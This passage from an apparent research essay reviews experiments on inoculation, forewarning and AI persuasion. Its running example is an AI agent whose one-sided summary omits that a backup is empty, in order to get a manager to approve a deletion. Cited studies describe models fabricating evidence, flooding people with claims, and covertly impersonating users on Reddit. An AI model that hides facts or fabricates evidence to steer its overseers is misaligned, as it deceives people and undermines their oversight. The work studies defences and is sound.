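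Experiments on selective accounts also need a different baseline from experiments on false claims. A false claim should have no influence, so people who heard it corrected should be compared with people who never heard it. A selective account gives true reasons, which should have some influence, so the right comparison is a group that heard both sides evenly. The usual correction experiment doesn't include such a group.

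The closest equivalent to the arson evidence may be a new description of the whole situation, rather than two facts added to the agent's account. The adviser could tell the manager that the migration has failed for the customers most likely to need their records, and that deleting the old database would make the failure permanent.

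## Experiments on warning and preparing people in advance

So far the adviser has always spoken after the agent. But if the manager knows on Monday that a deletion request will arrive on Friday, the adviser can prepare her before then. It could forewarn her that someone will try to persuade her. It could also use inoculation, or prebunking, which means showing her a weak version of an argument she is likely to hear, together with the answer to it. Either method might keep her from forming a one-sided view. But the adviser can't tell her that the backup folder is empty unless it has already checked.

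### McGuire's experiments

The psychologists William McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis published the first inoculation experiment in 1961. The name comes from vaccination, in which a weakened virus prepares the body for the real one. McGuire and Papageorgis used truisms, beliefs so widely shared that people rarely hear anyone attack them. They theorized that people who have never had to defend a belief have no answers ready.

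*Sixty Years Later* (Fransen, Mollen and colleagues, 2023) describes the inoculation procedure. People first read a text that gives a few arguments against a truism, which alerts them that the belief is open to attack, and then answers each argument. They rate how strongly they believe the truism. A few days later, they read a strong attack on it and rate their belief again. Another group starts with a text that only supports the truism, and a control group reads nothing before the attack. In the original experiment, the attack changed the inoculated group's beliefs the least.

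McGuire (1961), in *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, reports a follow-up in which some students read the defence after the attack, as a rebuttal. The 168 students read messages of about 600 words on four health truisms, such as the value of brushing one's teeth after every meal. On a scale where 15 meant complete agreement, belief averaged 12.44 when students read no attack and 9.94 when they read an attack with no defence. The last column of the table shows how much of that 2.5-point drop remained, first for defences that came before the attack and then for those that came after it.

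| Defence | Belief, defence before attack | Belief, defence after attack | Share of the attack's effect remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to the attack's own arguments | 12.16 | 12.31 | 0.11, 0.05 |
| Answers to different arguments | 9.96 | 9.62 | 0.99, 1.13 |
| Supporting reasons only | 10.54 | 10.42 | 0.76, 0.81 |
| Supporting reasons and answers to the attack's own arguments | 11.51 | 12.19 | 0.37, 0.10 |
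| Supporting reasons and answers to different arguments | 11.25 | 11.66 | 0.48, 0.31 |

Whether the defence came before or after the attack made no reliable difference. Its effect depended on whether it answered the arguments the students had read. A defence that did so removed about 95% of the attack's effect, while one that only added reasons for the original belief removed about 20%. This suggests that the adviser should answer the agent's three reasons, not just list reasons to keep the old database. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the adviser, though, because the students already accepted the truism and learned little from reasons for it, whereas the missing backup would be news to the manager.

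Answering arguments other than those used in the attack gave no protection. This was surprising because two earlier studies had found that inoculation also helped against arguments people hadn't seen. Those studies left two days or a week between the defence and the attack, whereas this experiment took place in one session. McGuire suggested that people who discover that a belief is open to attack need time to think of reasons for it. If so, protection against new arguments should grow for a while, then fade as people lose the motivation to think about the subject. In the combined defences, supporting reasons helped mainly when the attack used new arguments, which fits this idea.

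The students' confidence before the attack was a poor predictor of how well their beliefs would withstand it. Without an attack, students who had read only supporting reasons had the strongest belief (13.48), and those who had read only answers to objections had the weakest (11.30). Some of these averages come from as few as 24 ratings. The 11.30 average is lower than that of students who read the same kind of defence and then an attack, probably by chance.

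McGuire's results also help to explain why the two-sided programme about Russia's atomic bomb remained so persuasive after the opposing speaker. The programme gave supporting reasons and briefly addressed objections, and in McGuire's experiments that combination best resisted new arguments. The longer version of the agent's request, which answered a worry about the missing records, could inoculate the manager against the adviser in the same way.

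Inoculation doesn't depend on the belief being true, either. McGuire told the students afterwards that he had written all the messages as propaganda, not necessarily in line with the evidence. One of the four truisms was that everyone should have a chest X-ray each year to catch tuberculosis early. Doctors no longer recommend this, so inoculation helped students hold on to a belief that is wrong by today's standards.

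### Replications and averages

Fransen and colleagues repeated the original experiment with 679 Dutch students and two truisms, on the benefits of antibiotics and the importance of investing in education. The attack came two to seven days after the defence.

| Preparation | Belief before the attack | Belief after the attack | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoculation | 12.91 | 11.51 | 1.40 |
| Supporting reasons only | 13.38 | 10.97 | 2.40 |
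| None | 13.13 | 10.91 | 2.22 |

Inoculation reduced the drop by 37% compared with no preparation, and supporting reasons did not reduce it at all. But for the antibiotics truism alone, the inoculated students did not differ significantly from the unprepared ones. Fransen and colleagues, who reused McGuire's texts, suspect that arguments more than 60 years old were no longer convincing.

They also cite a 2010 meta-analysis by Banas and Rains, which found that inoculation made people more resistant than no preparation did, by the equivalent of a Cohen's d of about 0.4, and more resistant than supporting reasons did, by about 0.2. These are small to medium effects. The meta-analysis left out all of McGuire's own experiments because he had reported too few statistics, and only about half of the studies compared inoculation with supporting reasons.

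These experiments protected beliefs that people already held firmly. Fransen and colleagues excluded 188 students whose initial belief in a truism was too weak, and McGuire warned that the results might not hold for controversial beliefs. People who know that others disagree with them already have a motive to collect supporting reasons, so supporting texts might protect them better. The manager has no firm belief about this database. The nearest thing to a truism in her work is probably that nobody should delete the only copy of something. Inoculation might help her keep to that rule when an agent offers a good-sounding reason for an exception.

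Another kind of inoculation teaches people to recognize a misleading technique instead of rebutting a particular argument. In 2017, John Cook, Stephan Lewandowsky and Ullrich Ecker reported that explaining such techniques reduced the influence of misinformation about climate change. FORRT's *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the work, from 2021, which failed.

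### Inoculation written or led by AI

A chatbot can let people practise answering false claims before they encounter them. Szabó, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational Inoculation to Enhance Resistance to Misinformation*, built one that first takes the wrong side of a question, such as whether exercise helps mental health, then leads the user to refute it. Each of their 61 participants took four short lessons on different topics. They talked to the chatbot in one, wrote their own refutations of some misconceptions in another, read an essay supporting the truth in a third, and had no preparation in the remaining one. Each lesson ended with a persuasive essay full of false claims.

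After people read a false essay, their certainty about the truth fell by 0.5 points on a 15-point scale if they had prepared with the chatbot, 1.62 if they had prepared by writing, 1.8 if they had prepared by reading and 2.18 if they had not prepared. A direct comparison between the chatbot and no preparation was statistically significant (p = 0.001), but a test across all four conditions was not (p = 0.09). In a model that allowed for differences between people and topics, the chatbot's advantage was only 0.32 points (p = 0.39). The false essay came immediately after the preparation, so the experiment can't show whether any protection would last.

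Results from much larger samples suggest that the conversation itself may add little. Shortly before the 2024 US election, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, gave 5,432 registered voters either AI-written material answering rumours about voter fraud or faulty voter rolls, or material on an unrelated election topic. Everyone then read short published articles that made the false claims. The prebunking reduced belief in the rumours both immediately and when the researchers contacted people again after the election. It also reduced belief in rumours it had not addressed, whereas in McGuire's single-session experiment, answering some arguments did not protect people against different ones.

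Reading the material as an article reduced voters' belief in the rumours about as well as receiving it through a chatbot. Only one voter in ten was assigned the article, so the study could have missed a small difference. If the adviser can anticipate the agent's arguments, a short written note may well be enough.

### Warnings about a speaker's intentions

Often the adviser can't anticipate the arguments and can warn the manager only that the agent wants her approval. *Forewarned and forearmed* (Wood and Quinn, 2003), which contains two meta-analyses of forewarning, describes William Benoit's earlier synthesis of 12 studies. In that synthesis, people who were warned were less persuaded by the message that followed. Some other reviewers thought that a warning naming the topic and the speaker's position could make people either more resistant or more susceptible. Others pointed out that warnings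 can bias people's thoughts against the message, which would make them harder to persuade without making them better judges of it.

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a warning about AI in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. The warning stated that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that people can "prompt" them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present information selectively and emphasise one side (one-sided framing). Participants gave their opinion on a political question, and some then read the warning. All of them exchanged at least three messages with a model that argued for one side, then gave their opinion again.

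In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. The outcome measure combined four opinion questions with a choice between two organisations to receive a $100 donation. People who had read the warning were 1.81 points less persuaded on a 100-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.74 to 2.89).

In the second experiment, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 questions with Grok 4.5, such as whether to raise the federal minimum wage. The general warning reduced the change in opinion by 3.23 points, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053). A third group also learned which answer the model had instructions to promote, and their opinions changed by 3.50 points less than those of people with no warning. The two warnings did not differ detectably (p = 0.86), so people apparently didn't need to know which way the model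 would push. But each estimate is uncertain by more than three points, so naming the direction could still have a modest benefit.

Pooling both experiments, Orchinik and Rand found that warnings reduced the change in opinion by 48.1% (confidence interval 36.8% to 59.5%). In points, the reduction was 2.06, only about a quarter of the average 8.42-point change among people who were not warned. The two results can differ because the 48.1% is a weighted average of percentages, each calculated against its own control group, and a two-point reduction is half the change when the control group moved only four points. Overall, the warning removed roughly a quarter to a half of the model's apparent influence.

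Some of the 8.42 points may not be due to persuasion. The model nearly always argued against the participant's first answer, and people who give an extreme answer often give a milder one the next time, even if nobody argues with them. The comparison between people with and without a warning avoids this problem because they were assigned at random. More people dropped out of the second experiment after the specific warning (11.6%) than without a warning (7.9%), but leaving out the specific-warning group barely changed the pooled result (45.9%).

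The warning did not clearly reduce trust in generative AI. Trust fell by 0.83 points more among people who read the warning than among those who didn't, but the confidence interval ran from 2.35 points more to 0.69 points less. Everyone gave their final opinion right after the conversation, so we don't know whether the warning would still help days later.

### Why announcing the aim may change little

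Another study that announced the AI's aim seems to point the other way. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) had GPT-4 argue against a conspiracy theory that each participant believed. In the standard version, belief fell by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale. It still fell by 9.10 points among another 132 people who first read that the AI would try to persuade them that their belief was not true. When the researchers presented the conversation as a debate, belief fell by 11.85 points.

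The two results conflict less when both are expressed in points. After adjusting for initial belief, the announcement reduced the AI's effect by 1.79 points, close to Orchinik and Rand's 2.06. The reduction looks smaller as a percentage because the AI's total effect was larger in this experiment. The 95% credible interval ran from a reduction of 6.11 points to an increase of 2.48, and the experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than about 6 or 7 points. The researchers still estimated a probability of at least 97% that the announcement left half or more of the effect in place, but the data are quite compatible with a reduction by a quarter.

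The wording of the notices may explain some of the remaining difference. The instructions in the conspiracy experiment said what the AI wanted, but they also asked people to remember that it was "neutral and non-judgmental", and they didn't mention that it might leave things out. Orchinik and Rand's warning did mention this, and it worked about as well with or without naming the direction. This fits the earlier Bayesian example, in which the manager should discount the agent's three reasons because it selected them. If she knows that it wants her approval but assumes that it reports everything relevant, she has no reason to discount them. Neither experiment tested a warning about selection alone, so this explanation is a guess.

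Orchinik and Rand point out that warnings might work differently for factual beliefs, such as conspiracy theories, than for their political questions, which have reasonable arguments on both sides. When Costello and colleagues told the model to persuade without evidence or reasoning, belief fell by only 3.81 points, so most of the model's influence seems to have come from evidence. People can check whether evidence answers their own reasons for a belief without trusting whoever supplied it.

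But warnings seem to make evidence less persuasive too. In the housing experiment, some people heard facts and others heard emotional appeals, and Orchinik and Rand found no significant variation in the warning's effect across their 32 comparisons. Facts about housing may deserve more suspicion than facts about the moon landing, because a speaker can pick them from one side of a real dispute. If participants made that distinction, the warnings helped them judge better. But they may instead have become more cautious with any speaker whose motives they had reason to doubt.

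People who trusted AI more were persuaded only somewhat more. Across three experiments on conspiracy beliefs, people's beliefs changed by about two more points for each extra point of trust on a seven-point scale. Even people with well below average trust changed their beliefs by 10.7 points more than people who had talked about something else. A manager who distrusts AI may therefore still find the agent's reasons convincing.

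An experiment could separate these explanations by giving both notices to people who discuss both kinds of subject. It would also need a group that reads about selective presentation but not about an intention to persuade.

### Labels on AI-written text

A label that says only that an AI wrote a text is easier to apply than a warning, and laws and legislative proposals in the European Union and the United States already provide for such disclosure. Such a label seems to do little to reduce persuasion. In an experiment by Isabel Gallegos and colleagues, described in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026), 1,601 Americans read AI-written arguments about policies such as paying college athletes. Some texts had a label naming an expert AI model as the author, some had a label naming a human expert, and some had no label.

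The texts shifted support for the policies by 9.74 percentage points on average. The label made no significant difference to this shift, although 92% of participants said they believed it, and it did not change how accurate people thought the text was. The researchers chose less polarising issues, and the label called the AI an expert, which may have reassured some readers. They collected the data in 2024, and people's view of AI may have changed since then.

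A label of this kind gives readers a fact about the author but leaves them to work out what it implies. The manager already knows that an AI agent wrote her summary, so repeating this would give her no reason to suspect that the agent had omitted the backup. Even a more pointed label might not be enough. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) cites other research in which messages kept their influence despite being labelled as potentially biased. That evidence seems to conflict with Orchinik and Rand's result. One difference is that their participants read a full paragraph explaining how a model can mislead and then talked with the model, while a label is easy to overlook.

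### Spotting a technique on Instagram

Prebunking campaigns now run outside the laboratory, where people may scroll past a message in seconds. Van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues (2026), in *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, showed a 19-second video as an advertisement in a campaign that targeted 375,597 Instagram users aged 18 to 34 in the United Kingdom. The video warned about emotional manipulation and used an invented headline linking yoga to a "terrifying" cancer as its example.

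Between one and ten days later, users saw a poll in their feeds about which technique another invented headline used. Of the 403 people who answered in each group, 59.55% in the video group and 38.21% in the control group chose emotional manipulation. Five months later the figures were 66.39% and 43.98%, so the gap was still about 22 percentage points. This is unusual because, as van der Linden and colleagues note, the effects of inoculation often wear off. They suggest that a single technique is easy to remember, and cite research in which the effects of shorter lessons about one tactic lasted longer than those of broader lessons.

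The comparison has several weaknesses. Instagram's advertising system doesn't allow full random assignment. Only people who had watched at least half of the video could join the treatment group's poll, so that group may have been more interested in the subject from the start. About 1% of the users answered. The researchers couldn't tell whether the same people took part five months later, and fewer people answered in the video group (244) than in the control group (432).

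The poll was a narrow test because it had only one question with two possible answers, and "emotional manipulation" was the right answer. A user who had learned to call every headline manipulative would have been right. To detect that, the researchers would have needed a second headline that reported something alarming but true.

Recognising a technique is also only a small part of judging a case. Fransen and colleagues argue that people may know that a message is misleading and still change their beliefs because of it. The reverse problem is just as serious for the manager, who may not notice that the agent's summary is misleading. The summary contains no frightening language, and its claim that "99.6% of the records are already in the new database" is accurate. She could pass a test on every manipulation technique in the video and still find nothing wrong with the summary. Someone who had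 learned to distrust emotional language might even take the calm tone as a sign of reliability and the adviser's alarm about the backup as manipulation.

### More discerning or only harder to move

Suppose a warning halves the agent's influence on the manager, whatever the agent says. In the original example, the summary raises her confidence from 56 to 70. With the warning, it rises only to 63. If the balanced judgment is 50, the residual framing effect falls from 1 to 0.65, so she is better off. Now suppose every record has moved and a backup exists, so a manager who heard both sides would end at 70. The same warning leaves her at 63, seven points less confident than she should be in a sound request.

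Even a perfect warning of this kind could only keep her at 56, because it adds no facts. To reach 50, she has to learn about the backup and the warranty claims, or at least become less confident because she strongly suspects that something is missing.

Orchinik and Rand's experiments can't show whether their warning made people more discerning or only more sceptical, because every conversation was one-sided. Most participants heard arguments against their own opinion. Someone who had never considered those arguments might reasonably move a little towards them, and a balanced hearing might have moved her by the same amount. In that case, by reducing how far she moved, the warning would have left her further from a balanced judgment. Orchinik and Rand call for research on making people more discerning instead of more sceptical, including tests with persuasion that benefits people.

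Fan and colleagues came closer to such a test because they varied whether people had good reason to agree to the AI's request. Some of their 274 participants completed LLMimic, an interactive tutorial in which they played the part of a language model in training. They predicted words, imitated sample answers and chose between responses, and they saw how a model learns to persuade. The other participants watched a video about the history of AI. Everyone then talked to a chatbot that asked for a donation to Save the Children, asked for money without naming a specific cause, or recommended hotels and promoted some as "Featured".

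The tutorial lowered the odds of persuasion by 42% (p = 0.045). If 50% of the video group had agreed, this would correspond to about 37% of the tutorial group. Agreement fell in all three situations, including the charity request, which looks more like general resistance than discernment. But among people who paid, those who had taken the tutorial gave more on average to the charity ($71.81, compared with $62.54) and less to the chatbot with no cause ($43.18, compared with $60.82). These averages exclude everyone who refused, so the tutorial may have changed who paid as well as how much they gave.

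The conspiracy experiment offers some reassurance that warning people need not stop them from accepting sound advice. The AI was mostly arguing against false beliefs, and announcing its aim left most of its effect intact. van der Linden and colleagues also cite a recent meta-analysis in which inoculation helped people recognise manipulation without making them unduly suspicious of credible content. But such studies usually ask people to rate headlines or posts, while a manager weighing a request has to judge whether the reasons are sufficient as well as whether each statement is credible.

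A warning might help the manager more if it led her to look for the missing side. Fan and colleagues found a small sign of this: people who had taken the tutorial spent about a third longer with the hotel chatbot before they chose, though the researchers did not measure whether they chose better. The adviser could suggest something specific for the manager to check, for example by asking her to open the backup folder herself before she approves any deletion. That would protect her from a misleading request and delay a sound one by only a minute.

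## Measurements of how persuasive language models are

The further the first account moves a listener, the more a rebuttal has to undo. In the running example, the agent's summary raised the manager's confidence by 14 points. That figure was invented, but it is close to the shifts in opinion that researchers have measured after conversations with recent language models, mostly on political questions.

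### Two ratings and a neutral chat

In most of these experiments, participants rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, exchange messages with a model instructed to argue for one side, and rate the statement again. Other participants, picked at random, give the same two ratings but in between chat about an unrelated topic, such as firefighters or cats versus dogs in the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues. If average agreement ends at 64 among people who heard the arguments and 51 among those who had the neutral chat, the persuasive effect is 13 points.

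The neutral chat controls for people who would have changed their answer anyway. But no group heard both sides presented evenly, so the study measures the total persuasive effect, not only the part that a balanced presentation would remove.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the four experiments, participants discussed one of ten UK policy positions by text, typically for about 14 minutes, with either a human or a leading model such as Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4. The researchers did not tell participants which they were talking to, and they instructed the models to persuade by providing information.

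The human persuaders ranged from ordinary survey workers to world champions in debating:

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect on opinion (points) | Behind the AI by (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 selected laypeople | Best performers in a tournament of 1,154 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
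| 56 elite debaters | Chose the issues, about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The AI's own effect was therefore about 13 points. Among people who had opposed the position at the start, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group. The AI's lead over humans was 5.4 points among people who already knew more about the issue and 7.0 points among those who knew less.

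Forty-three of the debaters then came back for two four-hour coaching sessions. They practised against the AI that had beaten them, saw how far each of their old conversations had moved the other person, and could look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54% more checkable claims. Their effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be chance. They still trailed the AI by 4.1 points, compared with 6.0 before coaching. (The 6.0 comes from the debaters' own experiment, while the 4.6 in the table compares them with the AI's average over three experiments.)

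### Message length and the number of claims

The gap closed when the researchers made the AI's replies shorter and slower. Normally the AI answered in under a second with 294 words, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. In the coaching experiment, some participants talked to an AI that sent about 55 words after about 92 seconds. This AI had no detectable advantage over the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6).

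Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI's advantage comes from how many claims it can fit into a conversation. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the variation in the groups' persuasiveness. The restriction also lowered participants' ratings of argument strength and of how much they had learned by about 12 points each, roughly twice as much as it lowered their ratings of how well understood they felt.

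However, the experiment changed length and speed together, so it can't separate the effect of saying more from the effect of giving people less time to think of objections. The number of claims also doesn't explain every result. Judging by the reported increase, the coached debaters made only four or five claims per conversation, yet they tied with an AI that made 12.

An earlier and larger project supports the same conclusion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues. They collected 76,977 sets of answers. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, puts the number of participants at more than 42,000. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.34 points, and models told to use facts and evidence moved it by 10.60. Storytelling and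 appeals to the listener's moral values were less persuasive than facts. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Giving the model information about the participant added less than half a point on average, so an agent would not need to know much about the manager to persuade her.

Telling a model to rely on information does not always make it more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, reused that instruction and found no overall benefit in their first experiment, which had 12,988 participants. GPT-4.1 persuaded 17.1% of people when told only to persuade and 12.7% when told to use information, measured against a group that heard no arguments. Three other models did slightly better with the instruction. The volume of information is still the best-supported explanation of why AI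 is more persuasive than people, partly because the experiment that restricted the AI tested it directly.

It is an open question why more claims persuade people more, and the best reply depends on the answer. Each claim may add a little, in which case the adviser has to answer most of them. Or a long list may be more likely to contain the one reason that a particular reader finds convincing. The adviser could then ask the manager which reason that was and answer only that one. People may also take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, in which case it might help to point out that a model can produce forty arguments for almost anything. Hackenburg and colleagues say that their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

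### More claims and more errors

In *Levers*, automated fact-checking rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate, but accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. For example, 62% of claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate when it was told to use information, compared with 78% under other instructions. The errors look like a by-product of making so many claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

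Participants were poor at noticing errors. In the experiments with debaters, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Costello and colleagues also found no consistent advantage for the truth when models argued for or against conspiracy theories.

An adviser who checks a long AI case will therefore probably find mistakes in it. But checking 37 claims at two minutes each would take about an hour and a quarter, whereas the model wrote them in seconds. Removing the errors may not remove much of the influence, because the true claims also persuade, and checking the claims would not uncover an omission such as the missing backup.

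### Smaller shifts among voters

People change their views less when they already hold a firm opinion. Hause Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, report that support for the model's candidate rose by around 2 to 3 points out of 100, with the largest effect among people who had opposed that candidate. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, report that likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris after about six minutes.

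These shifts are small, but David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that they are substantially bigger than he would expect from campaign advertisements. The shift reached double digits on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, on which fewer people have a settled view. The manager's view of an old database is probably more like a view on that ballot measure than like loyalty to a party.

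Lin and colleagues also compared 27 tactics that the models used. Supplying facts was one of the strongest predictors of success, while trying to pre-empt objections was less common and less persuasive. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that messages which answer objections persuade slightly more, but the models chose their own tactics in each conversation and may have tried to pre-empt objections mainly with people who were already resisting.

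### How quickly the effect fades

*Levers* found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained one month after the conversation. Among the voters Lin and colleagues studied, about a third of the effect remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the people who had talked to debaters, canvassers, laypeople or AI systems five to ten months earlier. Among the 2,782 who rated the issues again, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

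The studies used different models and issues, so these figures don't form a single curve over time. They suggest that one conversation has a small but lasting effect, and that there would be little left for a rebuttal to undo months later. But the fading doesn't help when someone makes a decision the same day. If the manager approves the deletion soon after reading the agent's case, her confidence may return to its original 56 by the spring, but the database will already have been deleted. The follow-ups also don't cover an agent that repeats its case every week.

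### Answering a long case with a short one

Each participant in these experiments talked to one persuader and then gave a rating, without hearing an opponent. The experiments didn't test rebuttals, so the claims about rebuttals below are inferences from the measurements.

If the effects of opposing arguments simply add up, a manager whom an AI moves up by 12.9 points and an elite debater then moves down by 8.3 ends up 4.6 points above where she started. Taking her starting point as the balanced judgment, the residual framing effect is about 0.36. It would be 0.64 if a random layperson replaced the debater, and zero if a second, equally persuasive AI did. On this assumption, a short human rebuttal to a long AI case may fall short because it makes fewer claims, while a second AI could make as many claims as the first.

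There are three good reasons to doubt the sum. First, the debaters were making a fresh case, whereas an adviser can answer the one the manager has just read. In McGuire's experiments, direct answers undid far more of an attack than new supporting reasons did. Second, in the belief-adjustment model, a reply has more effect on a belief that someone has just strengthened. Third, claims differ greatly in weight. The four-word claim "There is no backup" should count for more than a dozen further facts about the cost of old software.

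Short messages can also persuade. In *Levers*, a 200-word message written by a model moved opinion by about 7 points, compared with about 10 for a full conversation with the same model. People in the debater study also couldn't paste in prepared text, but an adviser at work can. The volume problem is probably worst when the agent has many middling reasons, the adviser has only middling objections, and no single fact settles the matter.

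If a second AI argues the other side and each AI makes 37 claims, the manager has 74 to weigh and may be no better able to tell which ones matter.

### Ratings, donations and real decisions

Critics ask whether these shifts would carry over to decisions, since people can change a survey rating without giving anything up. In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave 2,888 people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Some had just talked to Claude Opus 4.6, and others to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. When participants received a new £1 about four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on how much they donated.

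Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that people may treat fractions of a pound quite differently from a real donation. Linch guesses that AIs are somewhere between the median person and the median professional at persuasion, broadly defined.

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Conversations with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The instructions and models that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Of eight strategies, instructing the AI to provide information about the issue was among the best for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures, although it still raised signing by 16.2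 points.

The correlation between effects on opinions and effects on actions was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instruction. With so few combinations, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5. The result weakens the case for treating a change in ratings as a measure of what people will do, but it doesn't prove that opinions and actions are unrelated. Effects on opinion were concentrated among people who did not yet support the cause, and effects on signing among those who already did. The manager leaned slightly towards deletion before she read anything, so a rebuttal might bring her rating back to 56 without stopping her from clicking "approve".

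The other main objection is that people may not pay attention to an AI outside an experiment. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that experiments are designed so that participants listen, and finds no sign that AI swayed voters in the 2026 US midterm elections. One campaign reported that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied to its chatbot. Simon also thinks that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them once they listen. Where people want to hear arguments, AI seems to persuade them outside the laboratory too. Linch describes a covert study on a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. Accounts run by GPT-4o ranked around the 98th percentile of users at changing minds, sometimes by inventing a personal history.

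The agent at the appliance company has much less trouble getting attention, because the work stops until the manager reads its request and answers. The manager also has advantages over the people in these experiments. She knows she is dealing with an AI, and she can open the database. She also has more at stake, because she will have to explain any lost warranty records to customers, while they risked at most a few pounds of bonus money or some unwanted email.

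## Experiments that rebut an AI after it has argued

Most experiments on AI persuasion end once the AI has made its case. Costello and colleagues added a correction because they had deliberately misled people about conspiracy theories and didn't want to leave them misled. Each person rated their belief before the first AI made its case, afterward, and again after a second AI corrected the first.

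Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a theory they were unsure about. To take part, they had to rate its truth between 25 and 75 on a 0–100 scale. A model then argued for or against the theory, typically for five to ten minutes. People who had heard the case for it next read that the AI might have used false or fabricated information, and had to confirm that they understood. They then talked to a new copy of GPT-4o that had the whole earlier conversation and the first model's instructions. Its task was to find and rebut each false claim.

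In the first experiment, with 1,092 people and GPT-4o without safeguards, the correction lowered belief by 19.2 points after a 13.6-point rise, for a net fall of 5.8. In the second, with 814 people and the standard GPT-4o, it lowered belief by 15.4 points after an 11.9-point rise, for a net fall of 3.2. (The figures don't add up exactly because the researchers adjusted the rises for people's initial beliefs.) One participant suspected that the government uses aircraft trails to control behaviour. Their belief rose from 49 to 99 after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, then fell to 10 after they were told in the second conversation that the trails are condensation.

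The persuaders in the fourth experiment included Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4, which raised belief by 16 to 23 points. The correcting model was still GPT-4o, which is much older, and it again reversed the effect. An adviser may not need to be as capable as the agent it answers, at least if it has access to everything the agent wrote and to the agent's goal.

### Three reference points

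Starting belief is only a stand-in for the balanced judgment. The results can also be compared with those of people who heard an AI argue only against their theory. Their belief fell by 12.1 points in the first experiment and 12.9 in the second.

| Reference point | Residual effect, first experiment | Residual effect, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Starting belief | −0.43 | −0.27 |
| Midpoint between the two one-sided groups | −0.51 | −0.22 |
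| People who heard only the case against | 0.24 | 0.39 |

The midpoint is a guess at what people would believe if they gave both cases equal weight. It is close to the starting belief because the two cases were about equally persuasive, so using it makes little difference.

The last row compares people who heard a false case and its correction with people who heard only the case against the theory. The first group finished 6 to 10 points more inclined to believe the theory, so the correction did not fully undo the false case. The share of the false case's effect that survived is close to the figure of about a third that Chan and colleagues' results suggested for retracted reports. A continued influence effect could therefore be present here even though belief fell below its starting point.

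One conversation, though, was meant to rebut the theory and the participant's own reasons for it, and the other to rebut particular claims, so the gap might only mean that the second was a weaker message. Testing this would have required a group that heard the corrector's points without first hearing the case for the theory.

### Why belief fell below its starting point

The simplest explanation is that people learned something. The plain correction in the warehouse story only withdrew a claim, so at best it could leave readers like someone who had never heard the claim. But the corrector of the conspiracy theories could explain what had really happened. The researchers' automated fact-check found 91% of the theories false, so someone who started out unsure had good reason to end up more doubtful.

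The belief-adjustment model, in which a negative message removes a fixed share of a person's current belief, may explain some of the rest. In the first experiment, people who heard only the case against the theory went from about 55 to 43, a loss of 22%. A 22% loss from 68.6, the level after the AI's case, would be 15.1 points, leaving people 1.5 points below where they started. The actual fall was 19.2 points, so something else probably contributed.

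People may have inferred from the fabrication that there might be no good evidence for the theory, since an AI trying to make the strongest case for it had to invent some. Barnett and colleagues' participants seem to have reasoned this way about contestants who showed a weak stick.

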